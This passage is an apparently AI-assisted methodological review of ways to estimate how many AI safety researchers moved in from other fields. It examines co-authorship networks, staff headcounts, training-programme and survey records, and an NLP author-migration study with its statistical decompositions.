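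Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations across the papers, but they made up more than 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for centrality. Most of them had moved in mid-career, rather than as graduate students leaving a university for a company or nonprofit after their first papers.

For both percentages to be true, the central group can contain at most about 300 of the 1,815 authors. A full quarter would be about 450 people, and 60% of them, about 270, would have several affiliations, but fewer than 182 authors do. The group is probably this small because most authors have only one paper in the corpus. Their co-authors are all directly linked to one another, so their centrality is exactly zero. The group above the 75th percentile would then be everyone with a score above zero.

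This also suggests a simpler explanation for the main finding. An author needs at least two papers both to show different affiliations across papers and to have a centrality above zero. People with several affiliations would therefore be overrepresented among the most central authors even if changing employer made no one more central. A fairer test would compare them only with other authors who have two or more papers.

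#### Movers between employers

The movers in this network changed employers, but they were already writing about safety before they moved, since all 200 papers are on safety. A vision professor who turned to safety and stayed at the same university would have only one affiliation and would not count as a mover.

The choice of papers also affects the other results. Searching for prominent researchers adds more of their papers, which makes them look more central. The corpus has nine authors for every paper, compared with about three in Roytburg and Miller's set, probably because well-known safety papers include company reports with long author lists. These lists connect many people at once, which may be why more than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group.

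Readers of the draft thought 200 papers was too few. The fellowship programme MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, and one reader estimated that adding similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Readers also questioned the finding that universities are more central than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fellowship programmes often borrow mentors from universities, and fellows may list the university where they are studying, so some of the universities' apparent centrality may be due to the programmes. The students agreed to check this.

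### Measuring moves with survival regression

In a much larger study, Jurowetzki and colleagues examined which AI researchers leave universities for companies. Their method could be adapted to moves between topics. For each year, they assigned every author to the institution that appeared on most of that author's papers, which kept internships and short visits from counting as moves. They excluded anyone whose publications covered less than five years or ended before 2015. Of the remaining 60,701 authors, 54,113 had stayed in universities or other public institutions, 1,837 had always been in industry, and 4,751 (8%) had moved from one to the other.

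They then used a Cox proportional hazards model, a form of survival regression. Medical researchers use such models to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here the event is a researcher's first year in industry, and the model estimates the chance of that event in each year for people who have not yet moved:

*chance of moving in year t = baseline chance in year t × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)*

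Each x is a characteristic of the researcher, such as citations or whether the person published on deep learning that year, and each β measures its effect. With only basic controls, the coefficient for deep learning was 0.568, so researchers who published on deep learning in a given year were about 1.8 times as likely to move that year as comparable researchers who did not. After Jurowetzki and colleagues added controls for citations, number of papers and co-authorship, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

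Before their model included citations and number of papers, each additional unit of co-authorship with people in industry went with a 4% higher chance of moving, but afterward it went with a 4% lower chance. So someone who found that people with safety co-authors were more likely to turn to safety would need to check whether these people simply wrote more papers.

They also found that moves tended to come early in a career, whereas most movers in the 200-paper network were mid-career. The two results are hard to compare, since the first covers only moves into industry, across all of AI, and the second covers job changes in any direction by fewer than 182 people who wrote well-known safety papers.

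To study moves into safety, a researcher would replace the first year in industry with the first year someone works mainly on safety. The method suits a fast-growing field because it can include people who have not moved by the end of the data (2025, for example) without assuming that they never will. Jurowetzki and colleagues left changes of topic for later work, and proposed comparing the text of researchers' papers before and after they joined a company.

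*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) applies a topic rule of this kind to AI as a whole. It labels each author as AI or non-AI in each year, depending on which kind of paper the author published more of, and records a move when the label changes from non-AI to AI. It also defines a subfield's inflow rate as the number of authors who moved in divided by all authors in the subfield, including beginners. The same rate for safety would be close to a yearly convert share by headcount. A majority rule would never count a professor who published two safety papers and three others every year as having moved into safety.

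### The search for a study of safety authors' histories

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work posted since January 2025 found no study that traces safety authors' earlier papers. The searches did not cover blogs or forums, where an informal study could have appeared.

The closest study found covers computer science in general. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the growth in papers came from more authors or from more papers per author. It splits credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by the average credit per author. On arXiv, growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The share is above 100% because the average credit per author fell slightly.

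Li and colleagues found that people who published on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025 had raised their output on average, but many newcomers with low output kept the overall average nearly flat. If safety has grown in the same way, established safety researchers could be writing more than before even with a stable number of papers per author.

Li and colleagues matched people who had just posted their first computer science paper on arXiv with records in OpenAlex and ORCID. They sorted these newcomers into people with earlier computer science papers, people with earlier papers only in other fields, people with no earlier record, and people they could not match. Most of the newcomers had published before.

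This is a good reason not to treat a first appearance in a corpus as the start of a career. It is weaker evidence of a change of topic, since someone who begins posting to arXiv after ten years of journal papers may still be working on the same subject. A study of safety would also need finer groups, because Li and colleagues' scheme would put a student with one earlier workshop paper on safety and a professor with sixty papers on computer vision in the same group, people with earlier computer science papers.

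## Headcounts, surveys and training-programme records

Some people who move into AI safety have few or no earlier papers in publication databases. An engineer with ten years at a software company may have published nothing before the move, and a study of author histories would probably class that person as field-trained. Staff counts, surveys and training-programme records cover some of these people, so they offer a partial check on conclusions drawn from publication records.

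### Two counts of safety staff

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations that work on reducing existential risk from advanced AI and estimated the number of technical researchers at each from team pages, LinkedIn, published work and conversations with staff. The total was 277, which he rounded to 300.

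For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations. He visited their websites and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of staff at each. He estimated a total of 604 full-time-equivalent staff at 67 active organisations, and rounded the staff total to 600. An earlier version of the post gave 620 because it listed one organisation twice.

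The 2022 estimate ranges from 99 to 558, so its upper end nearly reaches the 2025 figure. McAleese got the range by adding up the lowest guesses for every row and, separately, the highest. If the errors in different rows were independent, the range would be narrower, roughly 200 to 375.

The two lists also cover different people. The 2022 list has a row called "Other", with 80 independent researchers, programme scholars and students whom McAleese found on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. The 2025 list has no such row. Matching the remaining rows by hand gives this breakdown:

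| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups on both lists | 167 | 223 |
| Groups only on the 2025 list, founded by 2022 | – | 143 |
| Groups only on the 2025 list, founded in 2023 or later | – | 238 |
| Groups that had closed or left the list by 2025 | 30 | – |
| "Other" | 80 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

Groups on both lists grew by only a third in three years. If the 143 people in the second row had all been working on safety in 2022, the 2022 total would have been 420 and the field would have grown 1.4-fold. If we leave out the "Other" category, which has no equivalent in the 2025 list, staff at organisations grew about threefold, from 197 to 604. The reported doubling lies between these two figures.

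#### The growth curve

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to yearly staff totals from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. He had no staff counts for past years, so he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in the data from 2010 on. One reader, who remembered the field in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI then. McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

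Overstating the figures for early years makes growth look slower, so 21% a year is probably too low. The 2022 post gave 28% a year, on the assumption that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero. Over three years, growth would be 1.8-fold at 21% and 2.1-fold at 28%.

#### Who is missing

In a comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) said that McAleese had counted people at safety organisations, which left out the many academics who work on safety without using the label. The list also lacked many Chinese groups. The researcher estimated that CHAI had 18 technical FTEs, while the list had 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed.

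A third reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, and inferred that the 2025 total might also need to rise by 50% to 100%, to 900 to 1,200 FTEs. But McAleese's new growth assumption accounts for part of the upward revision, so this correction is probably too large.

McAleese says his method leaves out, for example, someone who identifies as a language model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. This person could be an occasional author of safety papers or someone partway through a move into the field. The headcount therefore omits many of the people a study of movers would most want to find.

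### Comparing staff with papers

By the Tracker's counts, safety papers at three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, about fifteenfold, while listed staff roughly doubled. Papers per listed FTE rose from 0.17 to 1.2, but this ratio doesn't measure productivity because many authors do not work at the listed organisations.

McAleese had expected people and papers to grow together. In 2022 he used Lotka's law, an old rule about how unevenly researchers publish:

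*number of people who write x papers = C / xⁿ*

C is the number of people who write one paper, and n sets how quickly the number of people falls as the number of papers rises. McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum. With C at 80, the formula gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. If C doubles and n stays the same, every term doubles, so total output doubles too. He therefore expected five times as many researchers to write five times as many papers.

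The conference counts don't fit this. At the 2022 ratio of papers to FTEs, 744 papers would have required about 4,300 FTEs. If the average paper has five authors, 744 papers have only about 3,700 author places, and many authors fill several places or spend part of the year on other work. People missing from the headcount therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and conference papers per full-time researcher must have risen too. One likely reason is that many of the people McAleese counted in 2022 rarely wrote for these conferences, whereas academics and students routinely do.

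#### Possible explanations

Academics and students from outside the listed organisations are probably the largest source of the extra papers. About five in six of the Tracker's 2026 safety papers had no link to the organisations and funders it searched for. In a 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations. There was also plenty of room to recruit researchers, as only 39% of the nearly 100 whom Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*.

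McAleese's list has few university labs, which account for about 130 of the 604 FTEs, and only one of them is in China. Leaving out labs understates the field's growth only if the missing labs grew faster than the listed organisations. A lab with ten safety researchers in both years would add ten to each total, which would slightly lower the growth rate.

People may also be writing more papers each. Li and colleagues found that this explained none of the long-run growth in AI preprints, but safety organisations may be different. If 16% of the 2025 safety papers had a link to the Tracker's list, as in 2026, that would be 119 papers. There were only 48 safety papers in 2022, so linked papers would have grown at least 2.5-fold, and fivefold if half of the 2022 papers had a link, while listed staff grew 2.2-fold. The comparison is rough, because the Tracker also counts a paper as linked when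 a university author thanks a safety funder.

Some of the growth may come from work that would once have appeared elsewhere. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that the most common type of publication among early alumni of the MATS programme was a post on the forum LessWrong, which 45% had written. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers a later group of 36 scholars, of whom 75% had published results in some form, and conferences had accepted 57% of those. The two reports measure different things, so they only weakly suggest that safety researchers now send more work to conferences.

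Finally, researchers may be describing the same kind of work differently. The Tracker's classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so a change of wording could change a paper's label. Headcounts do not show whether this has happened.

Each explanation would leave a different pattern in the data:

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and students from outside | Earlier papers and career start dates for the authors of the 744 papers | Most credit goes to people with no safety paper before 2023 |
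| More papers per person | Yearly output of a fixed group of people who worked on safety in 2022 | The group's average output rises severalfold |
| More work sent to conferences | The same group's preprints, workshop papers and forum posts | Total output is steady while the conference share rises |
| Existing work newly described as safety | Methods and references in each author's older and newer papers | The newer papers closely resemble the older ones |
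| University labs missing from the headcount | Staff lists from a random sample of departments in 2022 and 2025 | Unlisted labs grew faster than listed organisations |

Only the author histories in the first row would also give a convert share.

### Degrees and earlier work of MATS participants

MATS has published several reports on the people it trains. They give participants' degrees, but not how many had previously written machine learning papers or worked in industry.

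*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a survey of alumni from the programme's first four cohorts, carried out in early to mid 2024, which received 72 replies (a 46% response rate). The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%, or about 14 people. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes the next cohort of 63 scholars, of whom 48% were studying for a degree, 17% had a master's as their highest degree and 10% had a doctorate.

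A doctorate is a rough sign of an established publication record, so these figures suggest that converts in the strict sense are a minority of MATS participants. But people can have a publication record without a doctorate, such as a doctoral student with three papers on computer vision or a senior engineer who never did a PhD. MATS lists industry professionals, undergraduates, doctoral students and policy staff among its scholars but does not give the share of each. Many had also done some research before they arrived. According to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, applicants in practice need some concrete research output to get in. That output could be on safety or on another subject.

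A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni what they had done since the programme. MATS (2026) reports 123 responses but no response rate. Based on the podcast's figure of 446 alumni, roughly 28% replied. Of the 106 respondents who could be assigned to a cohort, about two-thirds had published since the programme and about one-third had a paper at a top conference.

According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its figures are also inconsistent, with 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations in the table but about 50% to 80% or more in the text. Even if a third of all 446 alumni had published at a top conference, that would be only about 150 people across all years, too few to account for most of the 744 safety papers in 2025.

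#### How selection shapes the cohorts

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to the forum discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. At these rates, a cohort's make-up depends heavily on the programme's selection criteria.

In 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track, which covers experimental research, with this formula:

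*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills*

MATS first multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with equal marks in all three parts would therefore lose 20% of their total score for having a distant background. The formula probably makes converts from distant fields a smaller share of the cohort than of the applicants, though MATS had practical reasons to prefer relevant experience.

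MATS may already hold most of the data needed to count researchers who switched to AI safety. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) compares application data with later publications, and its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) tracks education level and current enrolment. Adding each fellow's earlier papers would show how many had published on other subjects before they joined.

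### Surveys of safety researchers

No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of safety researchers which field they worked in before. The closest ones asked about age, time in safety research or current job.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, a technology company, recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so there is no response rate and the sample leans towards people who read those forums. Most respondents were under 30, about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Age and time in the field don't show whether the newer researchers came straight from a degree or had already written several papers on another topic.

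AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, ran an open survey in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares what 89 respondents in industry and 31 in academia said would help them. The respondents were interested in safety, but many may never have worked on it. One of the organisers estimated that half of them had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The survey asked for each person's current situation, so a software engineer who had left a doctorate in machine learning would count only as industry.

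Interviews give more detail about earlier careers, but cover few people. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy, law and communications. They described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. If any of them went on to write safety papers, they would probably look like beginners in publication data alone.

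### Who goes through a programme

Training programmes mostly attract people who lack what the programmes provide. MATS offers a mentor, a stipend and contact with other researchers. In its 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator at MATS, and 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on older interviews, notes that many safety researchers had been through early-career programmes at places such as CHAI.

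A professor of computer vision already has students, funding and colleagues, so she can start working on interpretability by giving a doctoral student a new project and submitting the paper to the usual conference. She will not appear in any programme's alumni survey, and if MATS has a record of her, it is probably as a mentor.

Training-programme records could under-represent established academics if they are less likely than students to enrol. Suppose 1,000 people start publishing on safety, of whom 300 are established academics and 700 are students or recent graduates. If 5% of the academics and 20% of the others go through a programme, its alumni will include 15 academics and 140 others. Established academics would then be about 10% of the alumni but 30% of the newcomers. Surveys of alumni can add a second bias, because people who left the field have less reason to reply.

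The available programme figures also cover only a small part of the literature. MATS is the primary organisation on about 2% of the Tracker's safety papers, so knowing exactly what share of its fellows moved from other machine learning research would still leave the origins of most safety authors unknown.

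## How author migration was measured in natural language processing

Jurgens tested a belief that had spread among NLP researchers, that their colleagues were leaving the field's own conferences for general machine learning ones such as NeurIPS and ICLR. This is the fullest recent study of researchers moving between neighbouring fields. It mainly tracks where people publish, and covers what they work on later, as one possible reason for the change. A safety study would need to focus mainly on what people work on, because a vision researcher can take up interpretability and still send every paper to NeurIPS.

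### Choosing the established authors

The language model, which was not given each paper's venue, labelled 63,132 of the 141,710 papers in Jurgens's corpus as NLP. Of these, 46,681 had appeared in language conferences and journals, 9,705 at general machine learning venues, and 6,746 at AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences that cover all of AI. Withholding the venue let Jurgens later separate a change of venue from a change of topic.

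The NLP label is broad because the prompt tells the model to accept work on alignment, on the interpretability of language models and on their biases, provided the contribution concerns language. A researcher who switched from machine translation to alignment training would therefore still count as an NLP author. The data probably contain many such moves into safety, but the label does not distinguish them from other NLP work.

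After linking each author's records across databases, Jurgens applied three filters to find people who were already established in NLP before large language models took over the field:

| Requirement | Authors left |
|---|---|
| Any paper in the corpus | 320,775 |
| At least one paper at these venues in 2015–2020 | 50,552 |
| At least three NLP papers in 2015–2020, making up at least half of the author's output | 5,403 |
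| At least one NLP paper in 2021–2026 | 4,181 |

The last filter removed 1,222 people, or 23% of those who had passed the others. Jurgens describes them as having left research, but the filter requires an NLP paper, so it also removes anyone who kept publishing only on other subjects. This matters little in a study of where NLP papers appear, but in a study of topic changes it would exclude the people who had changed most.

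### Where the established authors publish now

For each of the 4,181 authors, Jurgens calculated the share of papers that went to each kind of venue in 2015–2020 and again in 2021–2026:

*change for one author = share in 2021–2026 − share in 2015–2020*

He then averaged the changes, weighting every author equally. Because the calculation compares each author only with their own past, newcomers with different habits cannot produce the result. He ran it once on all of an author's papers and once on only those where the author was listed first or last.

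| Kind of venue | All papers (points) | First or last author (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main language conferences | −19.2 | −21.0 |
| Findings | +14.8 | +12.0 |
| Language workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Language journals | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| *All language venues* | *−9.0* | *−14.2* |
| General machine learning venues | +8.6 | +5.6 |
| AAAI and IJCAI | −4.6 | −4.8 |

Most of the 19.2-point fall is accounted for by Findings, a companion series that the language conferences started in 2020 for papers that are good enough to publish but miss the main programme. An author who publishes there has not left the field's conferences, so the 9.0-point fall across all language venues is the better measure of departure. That fall is close to the 8.6-point rise at general machine learning venues.

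The change is larger in the year-by-year averages because they do not blend early years with late ones. Language venues published 76–80% of these authors' papers until 2020 and 63% in 2025. The share published in general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025.

Jurgens also tried dividing years from 2017 to 2022, with three years of data on each side. The rise at machine learning venues appeared at every cutoff and grew from 1.7 points to 9.0, so it does not depend on splitting the data at 2020. It was about the same for junior and senior researchers. However, the most cited quarter of authors reduced their share at language venues by 8.4 points less than the least cited quarter did.

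An author's shares across venues should add up to 100% in both periods, so the changes should sum to zero. They instead sum to −4.9 points for all papers and −13.4 points for first- or last-author papers. The activity filter may contribute to the larger shortfall because it lets through people who have published only as middle authors since 2021. If the calculation gave them a share of zero in every venue for the later period, they would appear to leave language venues without moving anywhere else. Language venues held about 78% of these authors' papers before 2021, so the extra 8.5 missing points would lower the language share by about 6.6 points. That is more than the 5.2-point difference between the two columns, which Jurgens takes as a sign that authors choose their venues strategically. The filter would not explain the 4.9 points missing from the all-papers column.

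### Newcomers as a separate group

People who entered NLP after 2020 have no earlier record to compare with, so Jurgens studied newcomers separately. He looked at 3,568 authors who had written at least three NLP papers as first author, the first of them between 2019 and 2024, and checked where most of each person's first three appeared. Among those who started in 2019, 84% had published mostly at language venues and 5% mostly at general machine learning venues. Among those who started in 2024, the figures were 74% and 21%.

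Supervisors could explain this if new students publish where their professors do. To check, Jurgens fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to data on the 1,228 doctoral students with known or inferred start years. The odds that a student's early papers went mostly to language venues fell by about 11% with each later starting year, and the figure hardly changed when he removed the controls for supervisors. Students whose supervisors published only on NLP had about four times the odds of those whose supervisors published nothing on it, but Jurgens could identify the supervisor's record for only 374 of the students.

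The three-paper rule also gives later starters less time to qualify. Someone who started in 2019 had about seven years to write three first-author papers, while someone who started in 2024 had about two. The later groups therefore contain a higher proportion of fast publishers, who may also be more likely to aim for the large machine learning conferences. This problem would be worse in AI safety, where so many authors started recently.

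### Separating a change of topic from a change of venue

An established author's share at machine learning venues can rise in two ways. The author may move to topics that people usually publish there, or may keep the same topics and send the papers to different places. Jurgens separated the two with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to study wage gaps. For each kind of venue:

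*Δs = Σ (w′ₜ − wₜ) sₜ + Σ wₜ (s′ₜ − sₜ) + Σ (w′ₜ − wₜ)(s′ₜ − sₜ)*

Here wₜ is the fraction of the group's papers on topic t in the earlier period, sₜ is the fraction of those papers that went to the venue in question, and the prime marks the later period. Each sum runs over all topics. In order, the terms are:

- composition, the change we would see if authors had shifted between topics while each topic kept its old publishing habits
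- convention, the change we would see if authors had kept the same mix of topics and only the habits had changed
- interaction, which is positive when authors moved towards the topics whose habits were also shifting towards that venue.

The result depends on which period is the starting point, so Jurgens calculated it both ways and averaged the two. The interaction term has opposite signs in the two calculations, so averaging cancels it out.

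He did this with two sets of topics. The first was OpenAlex's subfields, which are coarse. The second was 50 clusters that software made by grouping the papers with similar titles and abstracts.

| Topics | Venue | Total change (points) | Composition | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields | Language | −1.4 | −3.4 | +2.0 |
| Subfields | General machine learning | +8.0 | +3.3 | +4.7 |
| Subfields | AAAI and IJCAI | −6.5 | +0.1 | −6.6 |
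| 50 clusters | Language | −8.3 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| 50 clusters | General machine learning | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.8 |
| 50 clusters | AAAI and IJCAI | −3.6 | +2.2 | −5.8 |

Jurgens concludes that convention drove most of the gain at machine learning venues. This holds under the coarse subfields, where convention accounts for 58% of the gain. Under the 50 clusters, changes in topic and convention contributed almost equally. The fall at language venues came from changes in topic under both the subfields and the clusters.

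The total change records only where papers appeared, so it should not depend on how they are grouped. Yet the fall at language venues is 1.4 points when papers are grouped by OpenAlex topic and 8.3 when they are grouped by cluster. Jurgens attributes the smaller figure to the most prolific authors, who dominate because the calculation gives every paper equal weight, but the cluster version weights papers the same way. The figures more likely differ because the two calculations used different papers, since OpenAlex has no topics for papers from the general machine learning venues. Clustering needs only a title and an abstract, so its result is probably more reliable.

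### Migrators and stayers

As a further test, Jurgens compared authors who had clearly moved with authors who had not. Migrators were those whose share at language venues had fallen by at least 10 points, and stayers were those whose share had changed by no more than 5. For each author he listed the fraction of papers on every topic before and after 2020, then compared the two lists by their cosine similarity:

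*similarity = Σ aₜbₜ / (√Σaₜ² × √Σbₜ²)*

Here aₜ and bₜ are the fractions of the author's papers on topic t in the earlier and later periods. An author with the same mix of topics in both periods scores 1, and one with no topics in common between the periods scores 0. Someone who divided their papers equally between two topics and then wrote only about one of them would score 0.71.

With the OpenAlex subfields, the median was about 0.95 for both migrators and stayers, which suggests that migrators changed venues but kept their topics. With the 50 clusters, migrators' topics changed noticeably more than stayers' did (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹).

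The coarse result is not very informative, because most papers fall under the single subfield "Artificial Intelligence". An author who switched from machine translation to jailbreaks could stay within that subfield and score close to 1.

Differences in how much authors publish also weaken the cluster result. One paper changes an author's venue share by 25 percentage points if the author has four papers, but by only 2 if the author has fifty, so migrators have probably written fewer papers than stayers on average. Topic mixes based on a few papers also vary more by chance, so migrators' topics would seem to change more than stayers' even if nobody had changed topic. A fairer test would match migrators with stayers who had written about as many papers.

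Jurgens also looked for a motive. He matched each paper at a general machine learning venue with the three most similar language-venue papers from the same year, and found that the machine learning papers had about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the gap was about 118%. He does not claim that the venue caused the difference. A safety study could use the same matching to test whether researchers' safety papers get more citations than their other work, which would be a reason to switch.

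### Earlier studies that followed topics

Two older studies of NLP tracked topics directly. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) followed about 11,000 authors through the papers of the ACL Anthology up to 2008. It used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find 73 meaningful topics. A paper counted toward a topic if the model attributed at least 10% of its text to that topic, so one paper could have several.

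They then grouped the years into three-year windows, because year-to-year moves were too noisy, and counted the authors who published on one topic in one window and on another in the next. This count includes people who took up the new topic and kept the old one. Applied to safety, it would combine researchers who switched to the field with those who only occasionally publish on it.

The most useful part for a safety study is a small case from 1989. That year the US government began sponsoring competitive evaluations of language systems, which brought speech recognition researchers to NLP conferences. Anderson and colleagues examined the 50 most prolific authors who first published there that year and found that 25 were speech researchers. After the evaluations ended, 16 of the 25 never published at these conferences again. The other nine stayed, mostly by switching to language topics.

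The true proportion who stayed was probably below nine in 25, because the researchers chose the 50 by total publications, and people who stayed had more years in which to publish. A study of safety authors that ended at the equivalent of 1993 would count people like all 25 as having moved into the field, including those who later left.

Anderson and colleagues also measured how many authors the field kept, by dividing the number who published in both of two neighbouring time windows by the number who published in either. Newcomers lower this ratio, although the paper argues that growth in the field does not bias it. If 100 authors all stay and 300 newcomers join them, the ratio is 25%. In a field growing as fast as AI safety, it would make retention look poor even if nobody left.

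#### First authors who were new to language models

Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring the share of authors who had moved in from other fields in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*. They used keywords to find 16,979 papers on language models among 418,000 computer science and statistics preprints posted between January 2018 and September 2023. The proportion of these papers whose first author had no earlier NLP preprint rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023. For last authors, it rose from 29% to 39%.

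The paper's abstract describes half of the first authors in 2023 as entering from other fields of computer science. The detailed figures give a lower number:

| First authors of language-model papers in 2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had an earlier NLP paper | 2,796 | 50% |
| Had earlier papers, but none on NLP | 1,570 | 28% |
| Had no earlier paper | 1,176 | 21% |

On this evidence, only the first authors in the middle row, about 28% of the total, had moved in from another field, and 21% seem to have been beginners. But the 28% includes people with a single earlier paper, whom most rules would not count as established. Movva and colleagues also matched authors by name without correcting for shared or changed names.

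Many of the 1,570 authors had not really changed topic. Those without an NLP background mostly applied language models to problems in their own fields, such as vision or software engineering, while experienced NLP authors published relatively more on interpretability. Computer security researchers who now write safety papers about attacks on chatbots could also still be working on the same topic as before.

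#### Changes of topic across computer science

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* sorts papers into AI, systems and theory and labels each author yearly based on their papers, a rule that would also suit safety. It records 918,862 changes of label among 3.7 million authors, and 53.8% of those changes were to AI. An author who splits papers about evenly between AI and systems can change label almost every year, so the number of lasting moves must be smaller. Mid-career researchers who had published more papers than about 82% of their peers were the most likely to move into AI. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), most of the 15 largest flows between subfields also went to AI.

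The career pattern differs from the one in Jurgens's data, where junior and senior authors changed venue to about the same extent. Sending a paper to a different conference takes little effort at any age, while a new topic can take years to learn. If safety follows the pattern for topics, most established researchers who move into it will be mid-career, and an analysis of last authors alone could miss some of them.

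### Adapting the design to AI safety

Jurgens started with authors who were already in the field and measured how far they had moved away from its conferences. A safety study has to start with people outside safety and measure how many came in. Each step of the design therefore needs changing:

| Step | In the NLP study | In a safety study |
|---|---|---|
| Established group | At least three NLP papers in 2015–2020, making up half of output | At least three papers in 2017–2022, none of them on safety |
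| Activity filter | At least one NLP paper in 2021–2026 | At least one paper on any subject from 2023 on |
| Outcome | Change in the share of papers at each kind of venue | Change in the share of papers on safety |
| Newcomers | Venue of the first three first-author NLP papers | Topic of the first three first-author papers on any subject |
| Decomposition | Changes of topic against changes of venue | Changes of topic against changes in how often work on a topic counts as safety |

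The baseline should end in 2022 because most of the growth that the AI Safety Research Tracker recorded came later. As in the NLP study, the researchers should repeat the analysis with other dividing years, because some people moved before 2023.

The activity filter must accept papers on any subject. If it required a safety paper, everyone in the sample would have moved into safety, leaving no comparison group. Without a filter, people who had stopped publishing, some of whom may have joined companies that publish little, would look like people who had decided against safety.

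The same arithmetic works if safety share replaces venue share. An author with no safety papers among ten in the baseline and six among twelve since then would have a change of 50 percentage points. The study would still need a threshold for calling someone a convert. The 10-point threshold that Jurgens used for migrators would be too low, because an author could pass it with one safety paper among ten and still be an occasional author by most definitions.

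The corpus would also need more venues. Jurgens's 23 venues cover language, machine learning and general AI, but leave out the main computer vision and security conferences. Of the earlier preprints by the new authors Movva and colleagues identified, 51% were in computer vision or machine learning, and these new authors had published relatively more on security than experienced authors. A safety study that left out these fields would misclassify some experienced researchers as beginners.

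For newcomers, the study could begin with the 25,521 doctoral students whom Jurgens identified as starting between 2019 and 2024 and having at least one first-author paper in his corpus. Those whose first papers were mostly on safety would count as field-trained. Their supervisors' records could show whether they came from established safety groups or from labs that were changing topic.

### Where the small number of early safety papers causes trouble

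The Tracker lists 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. If each had five authors, there would be 570 author places, so at most 190 people could have three papers each. The real number must be far lower, since many authors have only one paper. By comparison, Jurgens had 5,403 established NLP authors before applying the activity filter. With so few established safety authors, a safety study would need to add workshop papers, preprints and forum posts to measure reliably whether they had raised their own output or left for other topics.

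Nearly all of the many established authors outside safety start with a safety share of zero. In the NLP study, an author's share could go up or down, so random labelling errors would partly cancel. A share that starts at zero can only rise, so every paper the classifier wrongly labels as safety would look like a move into the field. The researchers could estimate the size of this effect by running the same analysis on another topic that was equally rare in 2022 and has not grown since.

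The decomposition's result also depends on which period's safety shares are used. Suppose that interpretability rises from 20% to 30% of a group's papers, while the safety share rises from 10% to 40% within interpretability and from 1% to 2% in all other topics. The group's overall safety share then rises from 2.8% to 13.4%, an increase of 10.6 points. The move into interpretability accounts for 0.9 points of this increase (8%) using the earlier period's safety shares within each topic, and 3.8 points (36%) using the later period's. Averaging the two would hide how uncertain the answer is, so a safety study should report both.

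In the NLP study, convention measured where authors sent papers on a given topic, but here it would measure how often papers on a given topic count as safety. That share could rise because interpretability researchers had turned to new questions, or because they had begun to mention safety in their abstracts. Someone would have to read a sample of the papers to find out which.

Even a successful copy of the design would not produce a convert share, because Jurgens never combined his two groups. Together they contain at most 7,749 people, under 6% of the 134,891 authors in the corpus with at least one NLP paper. His strict rules suited his question about committed researchers, but a convert share has to assign the credit for every safety paper, including the share that goes to the many authors with one or two papers who would fit neither group. A study of convert share would have to place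 those authors by looser rules or report their credit as unclassified.

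## Measuring a change of topic without topic labels

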